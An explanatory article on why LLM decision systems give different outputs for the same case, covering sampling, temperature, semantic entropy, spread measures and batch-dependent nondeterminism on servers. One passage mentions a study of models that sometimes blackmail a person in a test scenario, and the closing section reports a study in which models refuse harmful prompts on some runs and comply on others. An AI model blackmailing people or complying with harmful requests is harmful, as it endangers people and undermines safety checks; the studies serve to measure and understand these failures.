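# Stating and verifying the range of outputs a stochastic AI decision system can produce for one case

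## How one input comes to have many outputs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in small pieces and usually pick each piece partly by chance. An organisation that uses such a model to make decisions can therefore get different decisions on the same case. This rarely matters in casual conversation, but when the reply settles a refund or a job application, somebody may want to know beforehand which decisions the system can reach and how likely each one is. Statisticians, fairness researchers and computer scientists who verify software have worked on ways to state that range and check the statement. Their methods share the same basic ideas, most of which can be shown in one small example.

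*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used AI systems to settle consumer complaints from the public database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each complaint could end in no action, a non-monetary remedy such as a corrected record, or money. As a check, Priest put 3,600 texts (100 complaints, each written in 36 styles) through OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a second time, using the setting that should remove chance. The second decision matched the first for 97.2% of the texts, so about 100 texts got a different remedy even though their wording was unchanged.

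Suppose a customer complains that her bank posted a deposit late and then charged her a $35 overdraft fee. The model, which can answer in free text, outputs "Refund the fee" on the first run, "Correct the record" on the second, and "No action needed" on the third.

### Choosing one token

Before the model processes the complaint, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

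Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example of an agent that handles refund disputes and has only four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, respectively. The probability of looking up the order is e^2.5 (about 12.18) divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores (about 19.13), which is 0.637.

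A separate step, the decoder, has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest one every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, which means that this agent would deny the request about once in 50 runs. The temperature setting changes those odds. It divides every score by a number T before the softmax step, so a low T favours the leading token and a high T evens things out:

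| Next step | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The model's scores are the same in every column. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually decodes greedily instead.

Most systems that sample also cut off unlikely tokens first. Top-k truncation keeps the k likeliest tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. With p at 0.95 and temperature at 1, the refund agent's first three options add up to 0.981, so denial is cut off and the agent cannot deny the request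 at this step. The probabilities of the other three become 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. At temperature 2 with the same p, the first three options add up to only 0.92, so denial remains possible, with a probability of 0.079.

Whether an output is possible can depend on two numbers in a configuration file. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for computing guaranteed bounds on output probabilities, notes that its bounds hold for the distribution that the decoding settings produce. Customers cannot always choose these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message in which GPT-5 mini rejects every temperature except the default of 1.

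### The probability of a whole answer

Once the decoder has picked a token, it adds the token to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, by what probability theory calls the chain rule. For an input x and an answer of three tokens it reads:

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

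In this example, which uses the overdraft complaint again, the probabilities are invented and every answer has exactly three tokens. The first token is "Refund" with probability 0.30. After "Refund", the next token is "the" with probability 0.80, and after "Refund the", the next is "fee" with probability 0.90. The answer "Refund the fee" therefore has a probability of 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.216, and a longer answer would have more factors.

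Greedy decoding does not always find the likeliest answer. Suppose the likeliest first token is "No", with probability 0.40, and the likeliest tokens after it are "action" (0.50) and then "needed" (0.60). A greedy decoder would print "No action needed", which has probability 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.12. "Refund the fee" is nearly twice as probable, but the greedy decoder never reaches it because it picks the likeliest next token at each step without considering the tokens that could follow.

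Because every token becomes part of the input for the next one, a single draw can change everything after it. If the decoder follows "Refund" with "not", the output will probably be "Refund not due". *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that swapping one token for another probable one can significantly change the outcome of the rest of the text. In one of its examples, the answer to a question about the current British head of state can depend on whether the model has just written that the year is 2021 or 2024. The difference in the text can be small. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a data agent writes a database query for active customers in one run, and for active and pending customers in another.

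The output distribution is the full list of possible answers, each with its probability, for one fixed input under fixed settings. Nobody can write it out for a real system. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible answers of 20 tokens. Anyone who can see the token probabilities can still compute the probability of any particular answer.

### Where the chance comes from

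To sample a token, the system divides a line from 0 to 1 into one piece per token, each as long as the token's probability, then draws a random number and picks the token whose piece contains it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* compares this to throwing a dart at the line. For the refund agent at temperature 1, looking up the order takes the piece from 0 to 0.637, and escalation takes the piece from 0.637 to 0.839. A random number of 0.70 therefore selects escalation. At temperature 0.5, the lookup's piece extends to 0.869, so the same number selects the lookup.

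The random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose entire output sequence is determined by one starting number, the seed. If the random number counts as an input, the sampler is deterministic. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, writes it as a function that takes a next-token distribution and a number between 0 and 1 and returns a token, so the same two inputs always give the same token. Simmons then divides the system's inputs into those an observer can set, such as the prompt, and those an observer cannot, such as the random numbers. The word "stochastic" describes the second group, so the same system would be a fixed function to someone who also controlled the seed.

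Hydari and Iqbal argue by induction that two copies of a model produce the same output if they start from the same text and the same random number generator state. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token, so they start the next step with matching text and generator states. The paper's appendix includes code that tests this with two copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, on an ordinary processor. The argument holds only if both copies compute exactly the same probabilities, which may not happen on a commercial service.

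A company that logs its seeds, inputs and settings may be able to replay a disputed decision. The replay would show how the system reached that decision, but it would not tell a customer who was refused a refund how many other seeds would have given her one. Greedy decoding also hides how likely the other outputs were. In one of Simmons's examples, a language model simulates a coin flip and assigns a probability of 0.51 to heads and 0.49 to tails. The model returns heads every time under greedy decoding, so a tester who saw a hundred heads in a row could not tell that the probabilities were almost even.

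### From text to decision

The bank needs a remedy, but the model produces only text, so a device called the judge sorts the possible texts into decisions. The judge can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model. Priest's rule is very simple. The prompt asks for an answer in a fixed format with a field for the remedy (0, 1 or 2), and a program reads that field. The model also gives a short reason, whose wording can vary without affecting the decision.

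The probability of a decision is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that the judge assigns to it. If J(y) is the decision the judge reads from text y, then:

P(decision d | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all y with J(y) = d

In the overdraft example, suppose that "Refund" is followed by "not" with probability 0.15 and that all its other continuations pay the customer. The probability of paying the customer is then 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255. If every answer that starts with "No" is a refusal, the probability of no action is 0.40 plus 0.045 from the answers that start with "Refund not", or 0.445. No action is therefore the more probable decision, but counting identical strings would point to a refund because "Refund the fee" is the more probable wording.

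Some systems return probabilities without generating text. Jev, a commercial model that Priest also tested, gives a probability for each of the three remedies. When Priest scored 1,000 texts with Jev a second time, the most probable remedy still changed in 2.5% of cases.

Free text is harder to judge. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, and uses a language model to sort the responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. There is no standard way to choose such categories. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models and found no shared idea of what variation in text consists of. One of them had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named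 Fido, and wondered whether that counted as similar. The interviewees did agree that outputs can be consistent without being identical.

The choice of judge therefore affects how wide the range looks. Under a three-way rule like Priest's, a $10 refund and a $35 refund count as the same decision, although a customer who lost $35 might consider them different.

### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

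Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, often without showing it to the user. The decoder samples this chain token by token, like any other text, so two runs can reason their way to different places before the answer begins. If z stands for a chain of reasoning, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain the model might have written, a formula that *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out explicitly:

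P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x), summed over all z

Suppose the model concludes in 60% of its chains that the bank had disclosed the fee, and then pays in 5% of those runs. In the other 40%, it concludes that the bank made a mistake, and then pays in 90% of those runs. The overall probability that it pays is 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.39. But to someone who reads only one chain of either kind, the decision will look nearly certain.

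Real models can be split about this evenly. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to invite a job candidate for an interview, and ran each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts with variable answers, it answered yes 46.3% of the time on average. This shows that one run can be a poor guide to the next decision, but not how common such splits are, because they chose both the model and the prompts for their variability.

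The split between answers can also shift while the model is still reasoning. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stopped chains of reasoning at various points, sampled many continuations from each point and recorded the final answers. In one of their illustrations, 12 is the most likely answer at first, but the probability later shifts to 18. They call a run a "stochastic miss" when the correct answer was still the most likely one at the end of the reasoning but the decoder drew a wrong one.

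### Four layers of variation

A result for the same case can vary at four layers:

- The random draw can pick different tokens from the same distribution.
- The computation on the server can produce slightly different probabilities for an identical request, for instance because the provider processes it alongside other customers' requests.
- The wording of the input can change the distribution even when the facts of the case stay the same.
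- The choice of model or version can replace the distribution with another one, sometimes without the user noticing.

Agents that use tools have further sources of variation, such as databases that change between runs. About 100 of Priest's remedies changed between two runs that involved no tools. The wording was identical and the temperature was zero. The average decision also stayed the same, so there was no sign that OpenAI had altered the model. The most likely cause is therefore the server, though Priest did not trace it.

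## What a claim about the range of outputs can mean

Suppose a regulator asks the bank which remedies its system can reach on the overdraft complaint. In the invented example, the system takes no action with probability 0.445 and pays the customer with probability 0.255. Let the remaining 0.30 go to correcting her record. The bank could truthfully give four different answers:

| Type of claim | The bank's answer |
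|---|---|
| Every output with non-zero probability | No action, corrected record, payment |
| Every output above a threshold (here 0.40) | No action |
| A set that holds a stated share of the probability (here at least 70%) | No action, corrected record |
| The full distribution over decisions | No action 0.445, corrected record 0.30, payment 0.255 |

The answers seem this simple only because a judge has already assigned each text to one of three remedies. Some of these claims become useless when they are applied to the texts themselves, and others become very hard to check.

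### Every possible output

Under softmax, every token has a nonzero probability at every step, because e raised to any power is greater than zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) points out that every finite text the generation rules allow therefore has a nonzero probability too. A complete list of possible replies to the overdraft complaint would include an offer to refund a million dollars and the first page of *Moby-Dick*. The same list would be correct for any other complaint, so the regulator would learn nothing from it about this one.

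Truncation shortens the list by setting some token probabilities to zero, but it can remove plausible tokens. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give two examples from GPT-2. After "My name", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p truncation at 0.95 removes every other continuation, including the plausible "was". After "The", top-p leaves more than ten thousand words available. Whether a text is possible therefore depends on how plausible it is and how much probability the alternatives have.

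The shortened list is still far too long to use. If the decoder keeps the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it can produce 40⁵⁰ (about 10⁸⁰) different texts of 50 tokens.

A claim that a particular decision is impossible would be more useful. The refund agent described earlier could not deny a request at one step because truncation had removed that option. But that agent chose among four options with a single token. For a system that writes free text, the bank would have to show that truncation blocks every wording of a denial, whatever the model has written before it.

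### Every output above a threshold

Wu and colleagues study whether training that rewards verifiably correct answers gives a model new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely. Since every solution is technically possible before training, they set a minimum probability, ε, and count a question as within a model's reach only if the probability of a correct answer exceeds it.

A threshold has a practical meaning because an output's probability determines how soon someone is likely to see it. If an output has probability s, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 0.001, this is about 10% in 100 runs, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. A threshold also limits the length of the list. Because probabilities add up to one, at most 1,000 outputs can have a probability of 0.001 or more.

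The weak point in a claim about the range of outputs is deciding what counts as one output. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measure how likely a model is to reproduce passages from its training data. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B continues it word for word with probability 0.143, or about once in seven runs. Counting two other continuations that differ only slightly from the original raises the probability to at least 0.358.

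For some other passages, the exact text has a probability of zero, while the near copies have a combined probability above 0.85. A test for only the exact text would miss those passages. Nobody can check all the near copies one by one, because changing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than 10¹² variants.

### A set that holds most of the probability

The bank could also state that at least 70% of runs end in no action or a corrected record. The regulator would then know that at most 30% of runs end in some other outcome, but not what that outcome is. In this case it is the payment, which is the remedy the customer wants.

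A top-p setting of 0.9 applies to each token separately, so it is not this kind of claim. If the decoder keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each of 20 steps, the answers it can still produce had only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the total probability before truncation.

How large such a set must be depends on how the probability is spread, and the usual measure of that is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over all outputs

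Entropy is zero when one output has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Two raised to the power of the entropy H gives an effective number of outputs, which is the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy. The three remedies have an entropy of 1.54 bits and an effective number of 2.9, so the probability is split almost evenly among them.

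Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, apply the same idea to text. Their branching factor is the effective number of next tokens per step, averaged over an answer. They find that alignment tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, typically reduces it by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer it can fall from 12 to 1.2. Even a constant branching factor of 1.2 over 50 tokens gives an effective number of about 9,100 answers.

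### The full distribution over decisions

Sorting texts into decisions makes the list short enough to write out in full. Anyone with the bank's three probabilities can work out the other claims in the table for any threshold or share, but none of those claims is enough to recover the probabilities.

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, also starts from the gap between the probabilities over words that models give and the probabilities over states, such as diagnoses, that professionals need. Dixon proposes fixing the mapping from words to states in advance, in a form that others can test. The gap matters because spread over tokens and spread over decisions can move in opposite directions. In some of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, training made the choice of tokens more uncertain on average while the final answers became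 more concentrated.

The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what a typical output looks like, how widely the outputs vary, where they diverge and which ones are outliers. They considered outliers rare but especially important for reliability and safety. Most judged these things by reading the outputs, often from five to ten samples. One recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find unusual behaviours.

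A distribution over decisions shows the typical result and the spread, but it shows an outlier only if the judge has a category for it. If a reply refuses the refund and also reveals another customer's balance, a three-way rule records it as "no action".

Reif and colleagues also built a tool that merges overlapping outputs into one graph, and tested how well people read it compared with a plain list. Participants were 12 percentage points more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets was more diverse, but did about 6 points better with the list on questions about the details of a single set.

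### Grouping texts by meaning

Many questions have no fixed list of decisions, so the categories have to come from the answers themselves. The best-known method is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the seed. One of their examples is a question about which protein a cancer drug targets, where the model sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a different one. The method has three steps:

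1. Sample several answers to the same question. They use ten.
2. Sort the answers into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and compute the entropy over clusters. If the token probabilities are not available, use each cluster's share of the answers instead.

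Suppose ten answers are all worded differently, but seven name Paris and three name Lyon. There are ten distinct strings, with an entropy of 3.32 bits, but only two distinct meanings, with an entropy of 0.88 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5, entropy over token sequences scored 0.69, and semantic entropy scored 0.79.

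They also report a case where the method failed. When asked when a television service was launched, the model sometimes gave only the year and sometimes the full date. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method split the answers into two clusters and flagged a confabulation.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that this comparison step is the main weakness of this family of methods. They tested common comparison tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Models trained to detect implication gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris" and a longer sentence. Sentence encoders, which represent a text's content as a list of numbers, had the opposite problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted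 each other on the key fact.

One kind of tool therefore overstates the spread and the other understates it. When Hoche and colleagues replaced these tools with an encoder trained for the purpose, results improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. Farquhar and colleagues had mostly used GPT-3.5 to compare outputs and found that it agreed well with human raters, so the criticism applies less to their results than to cheaper versions of the method.

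Ten samples may also be too few. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) finds that the version based on cluster shares underestimates entropy at that sample size, partly because some meanings have not yet appeared. The total probability of those meanings is called the missing mass.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Position*. They argue that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are forms of clustering, with results that depend on settings nobody can justify independently. They compared the 10% of questions that semantic entropy ranked as most uncertain with the top 10% from another common method, which is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. At the rate of overlap they found, two such lists of 100 questions would share only about 15.

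A bank can avoid much of this trouble with a fixed remedy field like Priest's, because a short refusal and a long one then count as the same decision. Semantic clustering suits open questions better, where nobody can list the answers beforehand.

### Measures of spread

Take a case with two possible decisions, and let p be the probability of the right one. Four measures are common:

- **Agreement probability** is the chance that two independent runs match. Both can be right or both can be wrong, which gives p² + (1 − p)².
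- **Outcome consistency** is (2p − 1)². Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use it for AI agents.
- **Entropy** is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).
- **Pass^k** is the chance that all of k independent runs are right, or pᵏ.

Outcome consistency is calculated from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. It equals one minus the variance divided by 0.25, which is 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². This is also twice the agreement probability minus one, so the two measures contain the same information, but a coin flip scores 0 on outcome consistency and 0.5 on agreement probability.

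| p | Agreement probability | Outcome consistency | Entropy (bits) | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.00000001 |

A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise 0.90, 0.82, 0.64 or 0.43 for a system that is right 90% of the time. The vendor could even advertise the confusingly named pass@k, which counts a success if at least one of k runs is right and would be 0.99999999 for k = 8.

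The rows for 0.90 and 0.10 match in every column except the last. Agreement, consistency and entropy would not change if the two decisions were swapped, so they cannot distinguish a system that is usually right from one that is usually wrong.

With more than two possible decisions, the agreement probability is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the overdraft complaint that is 0.445² + 0.30² + 0.255², or 0.35, so two customers with identical complaints would get the same remedy only about a third of the time. The same formula applies if the two decisions come from separately trained models instead of two runs of one model.

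Some of these measures also change with the number of runs. If a tester estimates p from K runs and puts the estimate into the formula for outcome consistency, the result is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. With five runs, a system that decides by a fair coin flip would score 0.2 on average, although its true score is zero.

Entropy has a similar problem when testers rescale it. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, to make results from different sample sizes comparable. That works if every sample could have a different meaning. If only two decisions are possible, an even split scores 0.30 with ten samples and 0.15 with a hundred. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of possible decisions avoids this.

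The flip rate depends on the number of runs most of all. If a case has a minority decision with probability q, the chance that n runs include both decisions is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ. For q = 0.02 this gives:

| Runs per case | Chance of seeing both decisions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 87% |

A flip rate means little without the number of runs per case. A vendor could report 10% and an auditor 33% for the same system on the same cases, and both would be correct if they ran each case a different number of times.

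An average over cases can also hide different situations. In Priest's repeat test, 2.8% of the texts received a different remedy the second time. If the two runs were independent draws between two remedies, each text could have had about a 1.4% chance of getting its less likely remedy on any run. Alternatively, about 200 of the 3,600 texts could have had an even chance of either remedy, while the rest always received the same one. Two runs per text cannot distinguish these explanations, although the second would be much worse for the 200 customers concerned.

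### Consistent and wrong

A program that denied every complaint would have perfect agreement, zero entropy and a flip rate of zero, but it would be wrong whenever a customer deserved a refund. Spread describes how much a system's decisions vary, not how often they are right. Measuring accuracy requires an outside standard of what the right decision was.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, does not help when a model is systematically wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones on average, but the AUROC was only 0.58, so using low entropy to identify right answers would work little better than guessing.

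Detecting such errors takes information from outside the repeated answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that when a model keeps giving the same answer, other models disagree with it more often if the answer is wrong. Checking for disagreement could help the bank choose which consistent decisions to review, though several models can make the same error.

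Calibration is a separate property. A system is calibrated if about 80% of the decisions to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration describes groups of cases, so a single case cannot confirm or refute it.

Spread and calibration are different properties, as changing the temperature shows. The refund agent looks up the order with probability 0.637 at temperature 1 and 0.869 at temperature 0.5. If looking up the order is the right step in 64% of such disputes, the agent is well calibrated at temperature 1 and overconfident at temperature 0.5. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that confidence over meanings is systematically miscalibrated at the fixed temperatures in common use, and that tuning the temperature improved calibration.

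Some systems also state a confidence level, such as "I am 90% sure". The decoder samples those tokens like any others, so the figure can change from run to run and need not match the probability of the decision. As Dixon notes, a printed number does not establish reliability. To check the stated confidence, the bank would have to collect many decisions with the same figure and count how many were right.

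A well-calibrated system is not necessarily consistent. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.6 to a refund in each of 1,000 cases, and a refund is right in 600 of them. If the system samples its decisions, two runs on the same case agree only 52% of the time, and it is right in about 520 cases. With greedy decoding, it grants all 1,000 refunds on every run and is right in 600 cases. The other 400 decisions are wrong every time, so repeating the runs would not reveal the errors.

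## Why identical requests get different answers

A model at temperature zero uses greedy decoding, which draws no random numbers, so it should give the same answer every time. On a shared server it often doesn't, which probably explains why about 100 of Priest's 3,600 complaint texts got a different remedy on the second run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced the problem to the way servers add numbers. Most later attempts to fix it build on that work.

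### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A total can therefore depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 makes 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding each of the other two fours also gives 1000. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1000 and 8, and then 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but their totals can still depend on the order. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

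A language model's token scores come from a very large number of such sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers run these models on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work at the same time. To keep the cores busy, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes.

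*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two cores and rows of four numbers to add up. If there is only one row, the kernel splits it between the cores to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each core can take whole rows and add them from left to right. With the numbers above, a customer's total would be 1010 if she were alone on the server and 1000 if three other people were using it. Their presence changes how her total is rounded, even though none of their text enters her answer.

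The differences are normally tiny, and they change a greedy decoder's choice only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. Such near-ties are rare for any one token, but an answer can have hundreds of tokens. Once one token changes, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then usually differed again almost at once.

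The same thing can happen at higher temperatures. Each token has a segment of the line from 0 to 1, and rounding shifts the boundaries between segments slightly, so the same random number can select a different token.

### The explanation from concurrency

Many programmers believed a different explanation, as Willison (2025) admits he did. GPU cores work concurrently and finish in an unpredictable order. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition will vary from run to run, even when the input is identical.

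Thinking Machines Lab accepts that some kernels work this way, but points out that computing token scores normally involves none of them. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit, even though the cores were working concurrently. But multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows.

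A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore give the same answers. The server looks random to a customer because she can't control the other customers' requests, which are, in Simmons's terms, an input that the observer cannot set. Servers that use other kinds of processors instead of GPUs have the same problem, because they also change the order of addition with the batch size.

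If batch size causes the differences, processing each request alone should prevent them. Gond and colleagues agree, but say this would be much slower because most of the processor would sit idle.

### Keeping the order of addition constant

Thinking Machines Lab sent Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so a judge that looked only at the birthplace would put all 1,000 answers in one category.

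The lab then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. A standard kernel might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to occupy four cores, but use a different number of pieces when there are more or fewer cores to fill. The lab's kernels always use pieces of 256, with the remainder last. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

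This takes longer, because no single way of dividing the work suits both small and large batches. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a faster version for SGLang, a popular program for serving open models. Gond and colleagues tested what happens when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needs a repeatable answer. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Converted to the time needed for the same amount of work, the published costs are:

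| Measurement | Time compared with standard kernels |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 2.1 times |
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved version | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS, average | 1.3 times |
| Gond and colleagues, one request in 11 | 2.2 times |
| Zhao and colleagues, worst case | 3.8 times |

The models and hardware differ, so the table shows a range of overheads, not a ranking. Both 2026 papers propose methods with less overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens the fast way and then recheck them in blocks of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back and continues from the last one that did, but more than half of the requests never need this. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill up the batch with dummy requests to keep its size constant. Their method's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant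 kernels.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into both training and serving. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the loss of speed as minimal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), however, argues against deterministic inference as a goal and treats variability as essential to these models.

### What the software and the providers promise

vLLM, another popular serving program, has a batch-invariant mode, but it is still in beta and users have to switch it on, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The page lists the models on which the developers have verified the mode.

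*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing token scores bit by bit. It varied the batch size and other things that a server may do differently from one run to the next, such as cutting a long prompt into chunks or reusing stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text.

On Llama 3.1 8B, which is on vLLM's list, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. SGLang's mode also passed with one set of attention kernels. With another set, only 3 of 384 scores computed from the finished text matched those computed token by token. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list, both programs had mismatches in all four kinds of test. In one set-up, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, compared with 70 in its normal mode.

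A mismatch in the scores may not change any token, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug. But a bank can't show that its decisions will repeat just by saying it has switched on the deterministic mode. It would also have to name the model, kernels and hardware, and preferably test that combination.

Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that identical prompts with identical sampler states get identical scores and tokens. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes the model and set-up stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee likewise excludes changes to hardware, software version and number format, so a decision from last year may not repeat after the bank upgrades its server.

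Companies that sell access to AI models do not promise identical answers to identical requests. Anthropic warns developers that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI also returns a fingerprint that identifies its server configuration, so developers can notice when it changes. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, says some variation is "not uncommon" even when both the seed and the fingerprint match.

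Other models besides Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 mini also restrict the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature for Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. Schmalbach reports, citing Google's migration guide, that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer complains that the seed is deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from another. A bank that uses a model with a restricted temperature setting can't rule out variation from sampling by choosing temperature zero, let alone variation from the server.

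### Refusals that change from run to run

Variation between runs is a safety problem when a model refuses a dangerous request on one run and complies on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how often this happens, using 876 harmful prompts and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Larsen ran each prompt on each model at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature, which gave 70,080 responses. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

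The table gives the flip rate, which here is the share of prompts that got at least two different labels over the five seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
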